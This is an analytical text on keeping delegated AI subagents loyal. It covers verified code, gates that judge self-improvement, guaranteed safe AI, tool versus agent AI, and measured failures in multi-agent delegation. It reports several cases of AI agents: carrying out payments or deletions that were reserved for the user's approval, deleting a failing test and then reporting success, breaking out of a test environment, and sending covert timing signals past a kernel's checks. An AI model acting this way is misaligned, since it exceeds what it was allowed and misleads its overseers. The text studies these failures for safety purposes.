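If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula changes too. Either the proof no longer fits and the receiver rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the rules. Necula and Peter Lee had already tried the idea on small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. Checking took a few milliseconds, and the programs then ran without further checks.

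The scheme makes hidden information harmless in matters the rules cover. A merged system does not need to know what a delegate wants, because the checker accepts only programs that follow the rules, even from a hostile delegate. The delegate also bears most of the burden of providing assurance, as it does when it puts up a deposit.

### Verified kernels and compilers

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code and is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools.

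Testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel. Heiser (2009) counted 460 more found during verification: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Writing a proof exposes an error in a specification when the specification contradicts the code or itself, but not when the code contains the same error.

Heiser estimated that verifying another kernel of this kind would take about 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for building one by traditional methods. But changing verified code can take a lot of work. The developers once altered less than 5% of seL4's code in a way that broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort. Repairs like that would be a serious burden for a delegate that changes itself every day as it learns.

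CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy, translates C programs into machine code and comes with a proof that the translation preserves their behaviour. The program and proof together came to about 42,000 lines and took about 3 person-years. Yang and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), tested CompCert and several other compilers on random programs and found that all the others produced wrong code. In about six processor-years of testing CompCert, they found no such error in its verified part, and the errors they did find were in a part that the proof did not yet cover.

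Language models are reducing the work needed to produce proofs. Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the model only had to complete the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of the programs were short, and models have improved a great deal since. If the trend continues to larger programs, a merged system might need far less than 25 person-years of work to verify a kernel. But people wrote the specifications, so these results don't show that specifications are getting better.

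### No gate can judge every program

A merged system cannot build a gate that gives the right verdict on every possible delegate. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is "never opens the valve when the tank is full." Developers can still prove such a property for a particular program, as the seL4 developers did for their kernel.

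Moser and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI system that proposes updates to itself. In their simplest case, a program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise the score is 0. The current program scores 0. The proposed update contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

- It runs the gate on itself.
- If the gate approves, it outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

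For any gate that always reaches a verdict, there is an update that runs the gate on its own code and improves on the current program exactly when the gate rejects it. The gate is therefore wrong about that update whichever verdict it gives, so no such gate can accept all and only the improvements. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues say that for a single gate the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their construction adds an explicit example of an update that exploits the gate, and they have published Lean-checked versions of their main proofs.

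The impossibility results also rule out several apparent workarounds. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails too, because whoever writes the list can include an update whose behaviour depends on the program's choice. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, since a computer could turn it into a deterministic gate by simulating every sequence of coin tosses and taking the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the update that defeats it harder to find, but that update still exists, and proposers can learn how the gate behaves from its verdicts.

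The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because the person is not a program in the model. A merged system could not use this exception by consulting stored copies of its founders, because those copies are programs.

### Bounded tests and drift

The guarantees return if the gate uses a time-limited score instead of the true score. It runs each of a fixed number of proposals for a fixed number of steps and scores only what happens within that limit. The gate can then find an improvement in the measured score whenever the list contains one, and it never approves an update that fails to raise that score. The earlier trick no longer works because the update would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit, so the update would run out of time and score 0.

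However, this does not protect the true score. The table works through Moser and colleagues' chain of approved updates for ten tasks.

| Updates approved so far | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved if given enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first program solves every task, but so slowly that the gate counts them all as failures. Each update lets the program solve one more task quickly but makes it stop solving one of the slow tasks altogether. The gate had already counted that slow task as a failure, so it records only the gain. After five updates, the program solves half as many tasks as it did at first, even though every approval was correct by the gate's measure.

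None of these programs reacts to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend an occasional retest with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the retest schedule.

Real systems show related failures. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Hyperagents, a system whose improving agent can rewrite both a worker agent and its own method of improvement. The researchers added tasks to its benchmark involving websites with untrusted security certificates. The improving agent then told the worker to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

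Pu and colleagues also warn that changing the method of improvement can invalidate earlier verification. A proof about the old method does not cover updates from the new one.

### A gate that may reject good delegates

Arguably, a merged system needs only a gate that never approves a bad delegate, even if it sometimes rejects good ones. Rejecting a good delegate has some downside, but the system can build another. It can also write its delegates in a form that makes proofs easy.

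The theorems allow a gate that approves an update only if it comes with a valid proof of improvement. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never approves a bad update. It rejects the update that runs the gate on itself, which is an improvement, but this rejection loses the merged system only one good update. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements, but a merged system needs only a few. The merged system also chooses which programs to submit, whereas the theorems are about gates that must handle every program.

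Löb's theorem is an obstacle only if the gate uses a theory as strong as the merged system's own. Checking that a fuel program respects a limit takes much weaker mathematics.

The loss from rejecting unprovable delegates depends on the alternatives. Suppose the best provable delegate for a job is worth 80. Another delegate, about which nobody can prove anything useful, is worth 100 if it is loyal and causes a loss of 1,000 if it is not. The merged system should reject the unprovable delegate if the chance of disloyalty is above about 1.8%. If no provable delegate can do the job, the threshold rises to about 9%, because rejecting the unprovable one gives up the whole 100 instead of 20.

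The reply is therefore strongest for jobs such as controlling valves, isolating programs and translating code, where people have already written programs with proofs. It is much weaker for judging which of ten thousand rocks deserve a report. The best delegates for this kind of judgement today are learned networks, and a gate that required proof of good judgement would reject them all.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

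Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending verification from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change its surroundings and how uncertain that description is,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and
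- a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee need not be absolute and may, for example, show that the chance of a violation is below some limit. For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules, and the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers. The car would monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system with a simpler specification if they do not.

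Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone because failures can survive a great deal of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge is an estimate with a safety margin, not a proof.

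"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades a world model, a safety specification and a verifier by how much assurance each would give. The verifier scale has eleven levels, running from a few improvised tests at the bottom to a proof that people can read at the top, and the paper calls for one of the top three levels for strong guarantees. The highest-graded specification would completely encode what people want in every context, which nobody knows how to write.

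### What the critics dispute

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even small language models are far too large for today's verification tools. The models also calculate with rounded numbers, so a proof about exact numbers may be irrelevant, as with the 8-bit processor. He objects that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

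The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agreed in a reply that proving things directly about large networks is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network could compute in any way, but it would have to submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper would act only on plans with valid proofs. This is close to Necula's scheme, applied to actions instead of programs.

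Researchers can sometimes replace a network with a program. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports a toy example in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition has a short, exact specification, but nobody has written one for recognizing an interesting rock.

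Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the physical world. Engineers at JPL verified that the software that landed Perseverance would not fail because of bugs in its code, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson expects proofs about harder questions, such as whether a virus would harm a person, to be out of reach for a long time. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

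One commenter called this a straw man because the proposal also includes narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro said he would have experts approve a list of safe sequences and prove only that the machine makes nothing else. That proof is much easier, but safety then depends on the experts' list instead of the simulation.

*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. If the model claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45, and any plan that is safe at every temperature below 50 is safe in reality. Hatfield-Dodds replied that he did not believe anyone could build useful models of this kind for the risks that matter, and would like to see a demonstration.

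Such a cautious model is less useful the more it leaves uncertain. If a merged system has located a buried water pipe on Mars to within 5 metres, its gatekeeper can forbid drilling within 5 metres of the estimate and lose only a few sites. If the uncertainty is 5 kilometres, the gatekeeper forbids nearly every site.

A world model's errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is 0.001%, but only 37% if ε is 0.1%. A merged system would need an extremely accurate model to guarantee safety over years of independent work at Proxima Centauri.

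Learned models might help where nobody can write one by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic summary of its learned model as it goes, which a verifier can then reason about. But good predictions alone do not make a world model safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that errors in sensing, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

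Both sides accept that verification works for well-defined programs, but they disagree about how far it will extend. The critics' evidence about current science is strong, though some of it applies less to a merged system, which may not need to predict human bodies or political arguments. Dickson also objects that AI will help enough with world models only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late to protect people. A merged system might already be superintelligent, so this objection is much weaker for its own delegates. The system would still have to measure the rock at a site before it could prove anything about drilling there.

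### Faults below the proof

Even a correct proof about a program depends on the machine that runs it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proofs. The hardware must work as modeled and be free of tampering, so a cosmic ray that changes a stored number can void the guarantee. About 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and 1,200 lines that start the system, must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.

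Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They suggest extending proofs to the chips and adding sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with the hardware. Dickson replies that a proof about a design does not show that a physical machine matches it, and that checking this would take continual physical inspection. A merged system could inspect a chip made in its own factory more easily than a customer could, but it would lose that advantage after sending the chip somewhere distant, such as Mars.

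The list also matters for delegates that want to cooperate in secret. seL4's proof that programs cannot leak information to each other does not cover timing. Even if the kernel enforced every rule in its specification, a delegate could send a message to another on the same processor without permission to communicate. One would work in long and short bursts, and the other would measure the delays.

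### The slack that moves into the specification

Verification removes any slack that requires a delegate to break a proven rule, as long as the machine and the world behave as the proof assumes. If the merged system proves that a delegate cannot open a valve, read another delegate's memory or exceed a budget, it does not need to monitor the delegate for those actions or know the delegate's goals. This works even when the delegate is a learned network, because the system only has to prove properties of the barrier around the network.

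A proven rule does not constrain a delegate's choice among the actions that the rule permits. Suppose a rig provably never drills within 5 metres of a water pipe, and three sites are far enough away. Metal from them would be worth 9, 7 and 3 to the merged system. The delegate drills the third site because it wants the view there for its telescope. The merged system gets 6 less than it would have from the first site, and the proof is still valid. The merged system could tighten the specification to "drill the best site", but it delegated the choice because it did not know in advance which site would be best.

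The specification could instead require the delegate to choose in a particular way, for example by taking the site with the highest estimated value. A program that picks the largest number in a list is easy to verify. But if a learned network supplies the estimates, a disloyal network can still send the rig to the third site by giving that site the highest estimate. The discretion has moved from the drilling program to the network that produces the estimates.

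Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because an AI that always has to do better has a reason to exploit any flaw in the measure. This restriction fits a merged system badly. A system can completely satisfy "leak less than a litre a day" but not "produce as much of the founders' weighted sum as possible", so the merged system would have to turn its goal into a set of limits and targets. Where those don't fully capture the goal, a delegate can comply with them and still cause slack.

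Somebody also has to write the specification. The seL4 specification is about a third as long as the C code when both use the same notation, so the merged system could read specifications itself and leave the code and proofs to its subagents. If it also delegates the specifications, a disloyal subagent can pass the checker by writing a specification that permits what it wants, a program that meets that specification, and a valid proof.

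A loyal subagent can do similar damage by mistake. If it omits the rule for changing the founders' weights from the specification, the merged system will approve every delegate that also lacks the rule, and rechecking their proofs will never reveal the omission.

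## Delegating only to tools that have no goals

A verified barrier limits what a disloyal delegate can do, but the delegate keeps its own goals. A merged system could go further and create only delegates without goals. Only one coordinating part would pursue goals, and every other part would have a bounded task, such as translating a report or estimating how much metal a site holds. However capable these tools were, they could not cause slack, though they could still cause transmission errors.

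*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. In his definition, both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, but a tool shows the user that action and its likely effects, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that very powerful AI could too.

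### Services, planners and predictors

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) details the comprehensive AI services that Shah raised with Dai, in which many specialized systems replace one general AI. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might have superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Some services develop other services, so the collection can improve without any system rewriting itself.

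Drexler argues that strongly optimizing a service makes it safer if the score counts the resources the service uses. An efficient translator will not be able to plan a vehicle's route, because skills it never needs would take up memory and computation. This argument has weakened since 2019, because developers now build many services on a few large general models, and a model that translates well can usually also plan and write code. A merged system could still train narrow tools, but it would have to train each one separately.

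The services Drexler describes include building stable agents for particular tasks, but he thinks nobody needs a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals.

Another version of the proposal divides the components of an agent among separate systems. These components are goals, knowledge of the agent's situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. A company that hires a management consultant supplies the goals and carries out the plan, while the consultant does the planning. A merged system could likewise keep the goals, ask one tool for plans, choose one, and have a different tool carry it out.

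A capable planning tool might have motives of its own, as human advisers often do, but it can plan for an aim without having that aim. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob anyone. Much depends on how the merged system scores its planner. If the score reflects the results of whatever the system ends up doing, the planner gains by persuading the system to act in ways that raise its score. Drexler proposes scoring each option by what would happen if the client took it, and having the planner present several options with their costs, benefits and risks. He warns that competition may still favour planners with appealing messages. A merged system would recreate that competition if it kept the planners whose proposals it accepted most often.

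Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI". It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain what people have observed, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is trained to explain the data well rather than to have good effects on the world. Because a forecast can change what it forecasts, as when an election forecast sways voters, the system can answer as if it did not exist. Bengio and colleagues want it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more capable AI safely.

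*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the predictor. An ordinary program, called the scaffold, sends it questions and decides what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold compares the predicted odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the odds are 1 to 9,999 if it stays silent and 1 to 99 if it answers. Answering multiplies the odds by 101, so a scaffold that tolerates at most a tenfold increase will withhold the answer. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer allows the patch only if the forecast stays within preset limits.

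### Why agents may outperform tools

Branwen argues that people will prefer agents because they want results rather than advice, just as a driver wants to arrive rather than read directions. He also doubts that human approval adds much once AI is good enough. In chess teams of one person and one computer, the person at first chose most moves and the computer checked for blunders. By about 2007, these teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

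He also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that no human game in its data contained.

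Suppose a drill core 1,024 metres long changes from rock to ice at one unknown depth. A delegate that chooses each test after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range every time, so it locates the change to within a metre in 10 tests. A tool that receives the results of evenly spaced tests chosen beforehand needs about 1,000.

Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can choose only to report, which makes it a tool. It can therefore match any tool, and beat it wherever acting helps, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

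But a program of a few lines can halve a range, choosing its own data with no aim beyond finding the depth. Some of Branwen's readers make the same point about most of his examples, since a network that selects its training examples or settings is still far from autonomous. His examples show that delegates should make choices, which they can do without having aims beyond the task. His proof is about what an agent could do, not what it would want to do. An agent that could behave like a tool might choose not to, so a merged system could get less from the more capable delegate.

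Others reply that tools and agents specialize instead of competing. On this view, most of an AI's ability comes from learning to predict fixed data, and a small agentic layer can direct a large model that has no goals. This reply dates from the time of GPT-3.5 and is less convincing now, because developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results.

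Some of Branwen's case does not apply to a merged system. If the system has absorbed its rivals, no competitor can overtake it when it uses slower tools, though the delay would still be a drawback. In the chess teams, the checker had become weaker than the program it checked, but the coordinating part of a merged system may be its most capable part.

### Asking before each decision

Suppose a drill on Mars breaks down. The repair takes 200 steps of 3 minutes each, and the right choice at each step depends on what the last step revealed. Getting an answer from the centre takes 20 minutes. A subagent on site that may decide for itself finishes in 600 minutes, or 10 hours. A tool that must ask before every decision works for the same 10 hours but also waits for 200 × 20 = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, so the repair takes more than three days.

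The merged system can shorten the wait by writing a rule in advance for the steps it foresees, so the tool requests instructions only for the others. The table shows the total waiting time for the same repair in different places.

| Where the drill is | Question and answer | Tool asks about every step | Rule covers 90% of steps | Rule covers 99% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data centre | 5 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.01 milliseconds |
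| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 9 minutes | 52 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Mars | 20 minutes | 67 hours | 7 hours | 40 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 1,700 years | 170 years | 17 years |

If the merged system loses 1 unit for each minute a drill on Mars stays broken, asking about every decision loses 4,000 units, and the system should prefer the subagent unless it expects to lose more than 20 units per decision from slack and errors. If a rule covers 99% of the decisions, the system loses only 40 units by waiting, so the subagent is better only if it loses less than 0.2 units per decision. A good rule therefore makes a slightly disloyal subagent much less attractive. The tool can also save time by sending several questions together when none depends on the answer to another. If the 200 decisions fell into 20 such groups, it would wait 20 times instead of 200.

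A rule closes the gap only if the tool can detect cases the rule does not cover. If the rule classifies an unfamiliar fault as a familiar one, the tool will carry out the wrong repair without asking. This is a transmission error, but it can do more harm than waiting would have.

Drexler makes a similar case about people who use AI. He accepts that speed favours letting AI decide in missile defence or fast trading, but he expects people to keep control of strategy, because a strategy can include rapid responses that they approved long before. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and allows for an immediate counterstrike. He thinks that surprises requiring a large, fast and unplanned change of strategy will be rare. Such a surprise would mean a delay of 20 minutes on Mars and 8.5 years at Proxima Centauri.

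### Loops of tools

The merged system could avoid the 67 hours by putting the planning tool on the drill with a short program that repeatedly requests the best next step from the planner, carries it out, and reports the result back. Although the planner only answers questions and the program only follows a fixed rule, together they choose their own actions in pursuit of an assigned task, so they are a subagent.

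In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what they observe after each action. Their 2026 guarantees do not rule out this use. Setting this up takes little effort. In 2020, someone connected OpenAI's text-predicting model to a command line within weeks of its release to outside developers.

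Such a loop causes no slack if the program passes on the merged system's goal and the planner answers honestly. It even has an advantage over a trained subagent, because the goal is in a program that the merged system can read. A loop that nobody designed is more dangerous. Suppose one tool gives mines power in proportion to last month's output, another sends repair robots to the mines that use the most power, and a third sends new drills to the mines with the fewest breakdowns. A mine that starts with slightly higher output will get more power, then more repairs, then more drills, even if another mine has richer ore. None of the tools prefers that mine, but an observer could predict their joint behaviour by assuming that they all did.

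At first this loss is a transmission error, because giving the tools information about the ore would correct it. It could become slack if the merged system kept copying whichever combinations of tools grew fastest. Over many rounds, this would favour combinations that gain power whether or not they produce metal, and better information would not change them. Drexler acknowledges that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, just as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for more study of how to avoid such behaviour.

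A tool might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of everything its user controls, and that the user's most effective resource may be the AI itself. A planner asked for the fastest way to repair the drill could honestly answer that the merged system should send the planner to Mars and let it decide. According to the table, this answer is correct. Describing such a plan does not require wanting it, though one reader objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be one. The merged system can refuse, but it then has to accept the delay.

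### Aims that come from training

This section has so far assumed that tools have no goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is better evidence of initiative than of slack, since o1 was trying to complete its assigned task.

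Bengio and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified "implicit agency", and they trace it to two sources. First, a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. To prevent this, they would label "an engineer said the site is safe" and "the site is safe" as different kinds of statement in the training data, so that the predictor treats what people say and want as evidence to explain. Second, a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to influence people instead of informing them. They would therefore never let the consequences of a prediction affect training.

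They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a harmful plan gets past the scaffold only if the predictor understates the danger on six related questions. A predictor that made independent errors, understating one danger in ten, would let the plan through about one time in a million, whereas a predictor with a goal that the plan served would understate all six.

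Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor, but the proof relies on the assumption that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, which they argue for but do not prove. They also state what data labelling must achieve without giving a finished method, and they exclude misuse and honest mistakes. These exclusions matter less to a merged system, which would be the tool's only user and could count honest mistakes as transmission errors. It is harder to tell how much ability the system would give up, since a predictor that never learns from the results of its own actions could not improve as AlphaGo did by playing itself.

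### The coordinating part as a bottleneck

Keeping every decision in one place limits the speed of the whole system. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much time the other parts take. If a human overseer takes up half of a trading program's decision time, faster computers can at most double its speed. In the Mars repair, waiting takes 4,000 of the 4,600 minutes, so even an infinitely fast tool would finish only 13% sooner.

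The coordinating part can run out of attention even when its tools are nearby. If it needs one second to answer a question and each tool asks one every half hour, it can serve 1,800 tools. A merged system with 10,000 tools would need six coordinators, each using its own judgement. They could reintroduce slack, but the merged system would have six delegates to keep loyal instead of 10,000. The coordinators could be copies of the original coordinating part. The copies would have the same goal at first but could drift from it, and they would share any faults the original had.

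One writer argued in 2026 that agency tends to move up to the coordinating level in this way. Solving a problem from scratch takes much more computation than finding and adapting a stored solution. As the stock of solutions grows, fewer parts need the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and easy communication lets each part specialize and rely on the others. A liver cell, for example, cannot live alone, but the body it belongs to can. The writer expects few parts to remain self-sufficient agents, though the whole they form will be one. He makes an exception for probes far from home, which cannot wait for advice and have to solve problems themselves.

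The argument is admittedly speculative and relies heavily on analogies with trade and biology. It also assumes many AIs that exchange information very quickly but remain partly separate, which may not describe a merged system. Its exception agrees with the Mars example, since tools that ask for instructions lose little time inside a data centre but are far too slow between stars. If the argument is right, a merged system could give up most of its subagents without losing much, but its tools would carry out whatever the coordinating part decided. If that part's weight on the first founder's goal slipped from 0.5 to 0.3, a subagent that had kept the original goal might object to planting a forest where the founders would have wanted telescopes, but a tool would plant it.

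## What happens when language-model agents delegate

Several coding products already let language models decide when to start subagents, so researchers can measure what goes wrong when these models delegate.

An orchestrator delegates by sending a written brief to a new instance of a model. This subagent starts with a fresh context (the text a model can take into account), which holds little more than the brief. It searches the web, reads files or runs programs, and returns a final answer. In the systems built for *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator received only that answer, not the steps behind it. Delegation keeps each context short, which helps because models get worse as their contexts fill up. If a user asks for the release years of five books, a single agent still has the web pages about the first book in its context when it looks up the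 fifth. Five subagents can each look up one book, and they can work at the same time.

Models differ in how readily they delegate. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave models long file reviews and let them decide whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Claude Opus 5 apparently uses them only when asked.

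The brief an agent gives its subagent and the answer the subagent returns are both summaries, and either can leave out something important. Losses caused by these omissions, or by a subagent too weak for the task, are transmission errors, not slack.

### Limits that get lost on the way down

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether limits set by a user still hold when subagents do the work. Each of its 600 office tasks, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, requires some preparation and reserves a further step for the user's approval. In one, the agents must check pending payments to vendors and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payments until the user approves, though they have the tools to do so. Nobody tries to trick the agents, so the only pressure to overstep is the ordinary tendency to finish a job.

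The researchers gave the same tasks and tools to a single agent, to networks of two to eight peers that hand work to each other, and to trees in which supervisors divide the work among two to eight workers. The table shows averages over five models, in percent of tasks.

| Arrangement | Completed all required steps | Carried out a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1 | 0.4 |
| Peers | 86.1 | 0.7 |
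| Tree with one level of supervisors | 93.9 | 2.7 |
| Tree with two levels | 98.1 | 11.7 |
| Tree with three levels | 98.6 | 19.8 |

Adding a third level of supervisors raises completion by half a point and overstepping by eight points. The number of agents does not explain the increase in overstepping, because eight agents working as peers overstepped in under 1% of tasks.

A separate language model read the record of each run and judged whether the limit still applied when it reached the agent doing the work. In shallow and deep trees alike, more than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, where the top agent restates the user's request. Deeper trees therefore did not lose more limits, but they had more agents that could act on a loss that had already happened.

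How often subagents overstep depends on both the model that restates the task and the model that carries it out. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, more than any other model, but its workers overstepped in only 1.0% of tasks in the trees. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, lost the limit in 1.2% of runs and overstepped in 9.4% of tasks in the trees. When Xu and colleagues put Sol in charge of Nano workers, as a company might to save money, the overstepping rate rose to 24.9%, which a buyer would not have predicted from testing the two models separately.

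Xu and colleagues recount a similar incident from July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorized.

When the same models worked alone from the user's own words, they respected the limit in 99.6% of tasks, which suggests that most of the harm came from lost instructions. But the figures for some individual models do not fit this explanation. In three-level trees, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judging model found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. In nearly all of these cases, the worker apparently had the limit in its brief and overstepped it anyway.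 The judging model caught 83% of the lost limits that people had found in a sample, but its error rate is too small to explain the gap.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour in Sol to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating any action as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. If a worker puts finishing ahead of the limit, it has an aim its principal does not share, so part of the overstepping may be slack. That aim would be weak and changeable, because it almost disappears when the same model works alone.

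Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the wider pattern constraint drift, meaning that a safety rule loses its force during a job although nobody has revoked it. They argue the case mostly from coding agents and describe five ways it can happen:

- An agent's notes shorten "do not delete anything outside this folder" to "clean up irrelevant files".
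- Permission to read a file turns into permission to edit it as the task passes to another agent.
- A secret key ends up in a message between agents.
- A log records that an agent deleted a file, but not who allowed it.
- An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

Li and colleagues distinguish constraint drift, in which the system fails to keep a correct rule, from the better-known problem of a badly chosen objective. The first four cases are therefore transmission errors. The last looks more like slack, because weakening the rule makes the agent appear successful.

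Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. In the first, a separate component reads the user's original request, writes a rule for every tool, and checks each action against those rules. In the second, agents pass the rules along with the task, and each agent may tighten them but not loosen them. The second remedy stopped every reserved action. But the agents passing on the rules could not foresee what the workers would need and tightened them far too much, so the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required, and completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The first remedy let a few violations through, but it blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points.

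The system that Li and colleagues propose uses both ideas. It keeps a signed record of the rules that every critical action must satisfy, and it passes permissions from agent to agent. The experiment supports keeping the record and gives a reason to be careful about passing on permissions. A merged system could use such a record even at a distance by sending a subagent to Mars with an unaltered copy of the original limits, so that checks would not have to wait for a signal. The copy would go out of date if the limits changed.

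### Failures that the orchestrator never hears about

Stojanovska and colleagues asked four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for facts such as the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates and the growth rates of economies. Some of the facts were old enough that a model might remember them from training, and others were too recent. The orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model, and only the subagents could search the web. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

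| Arrangement | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

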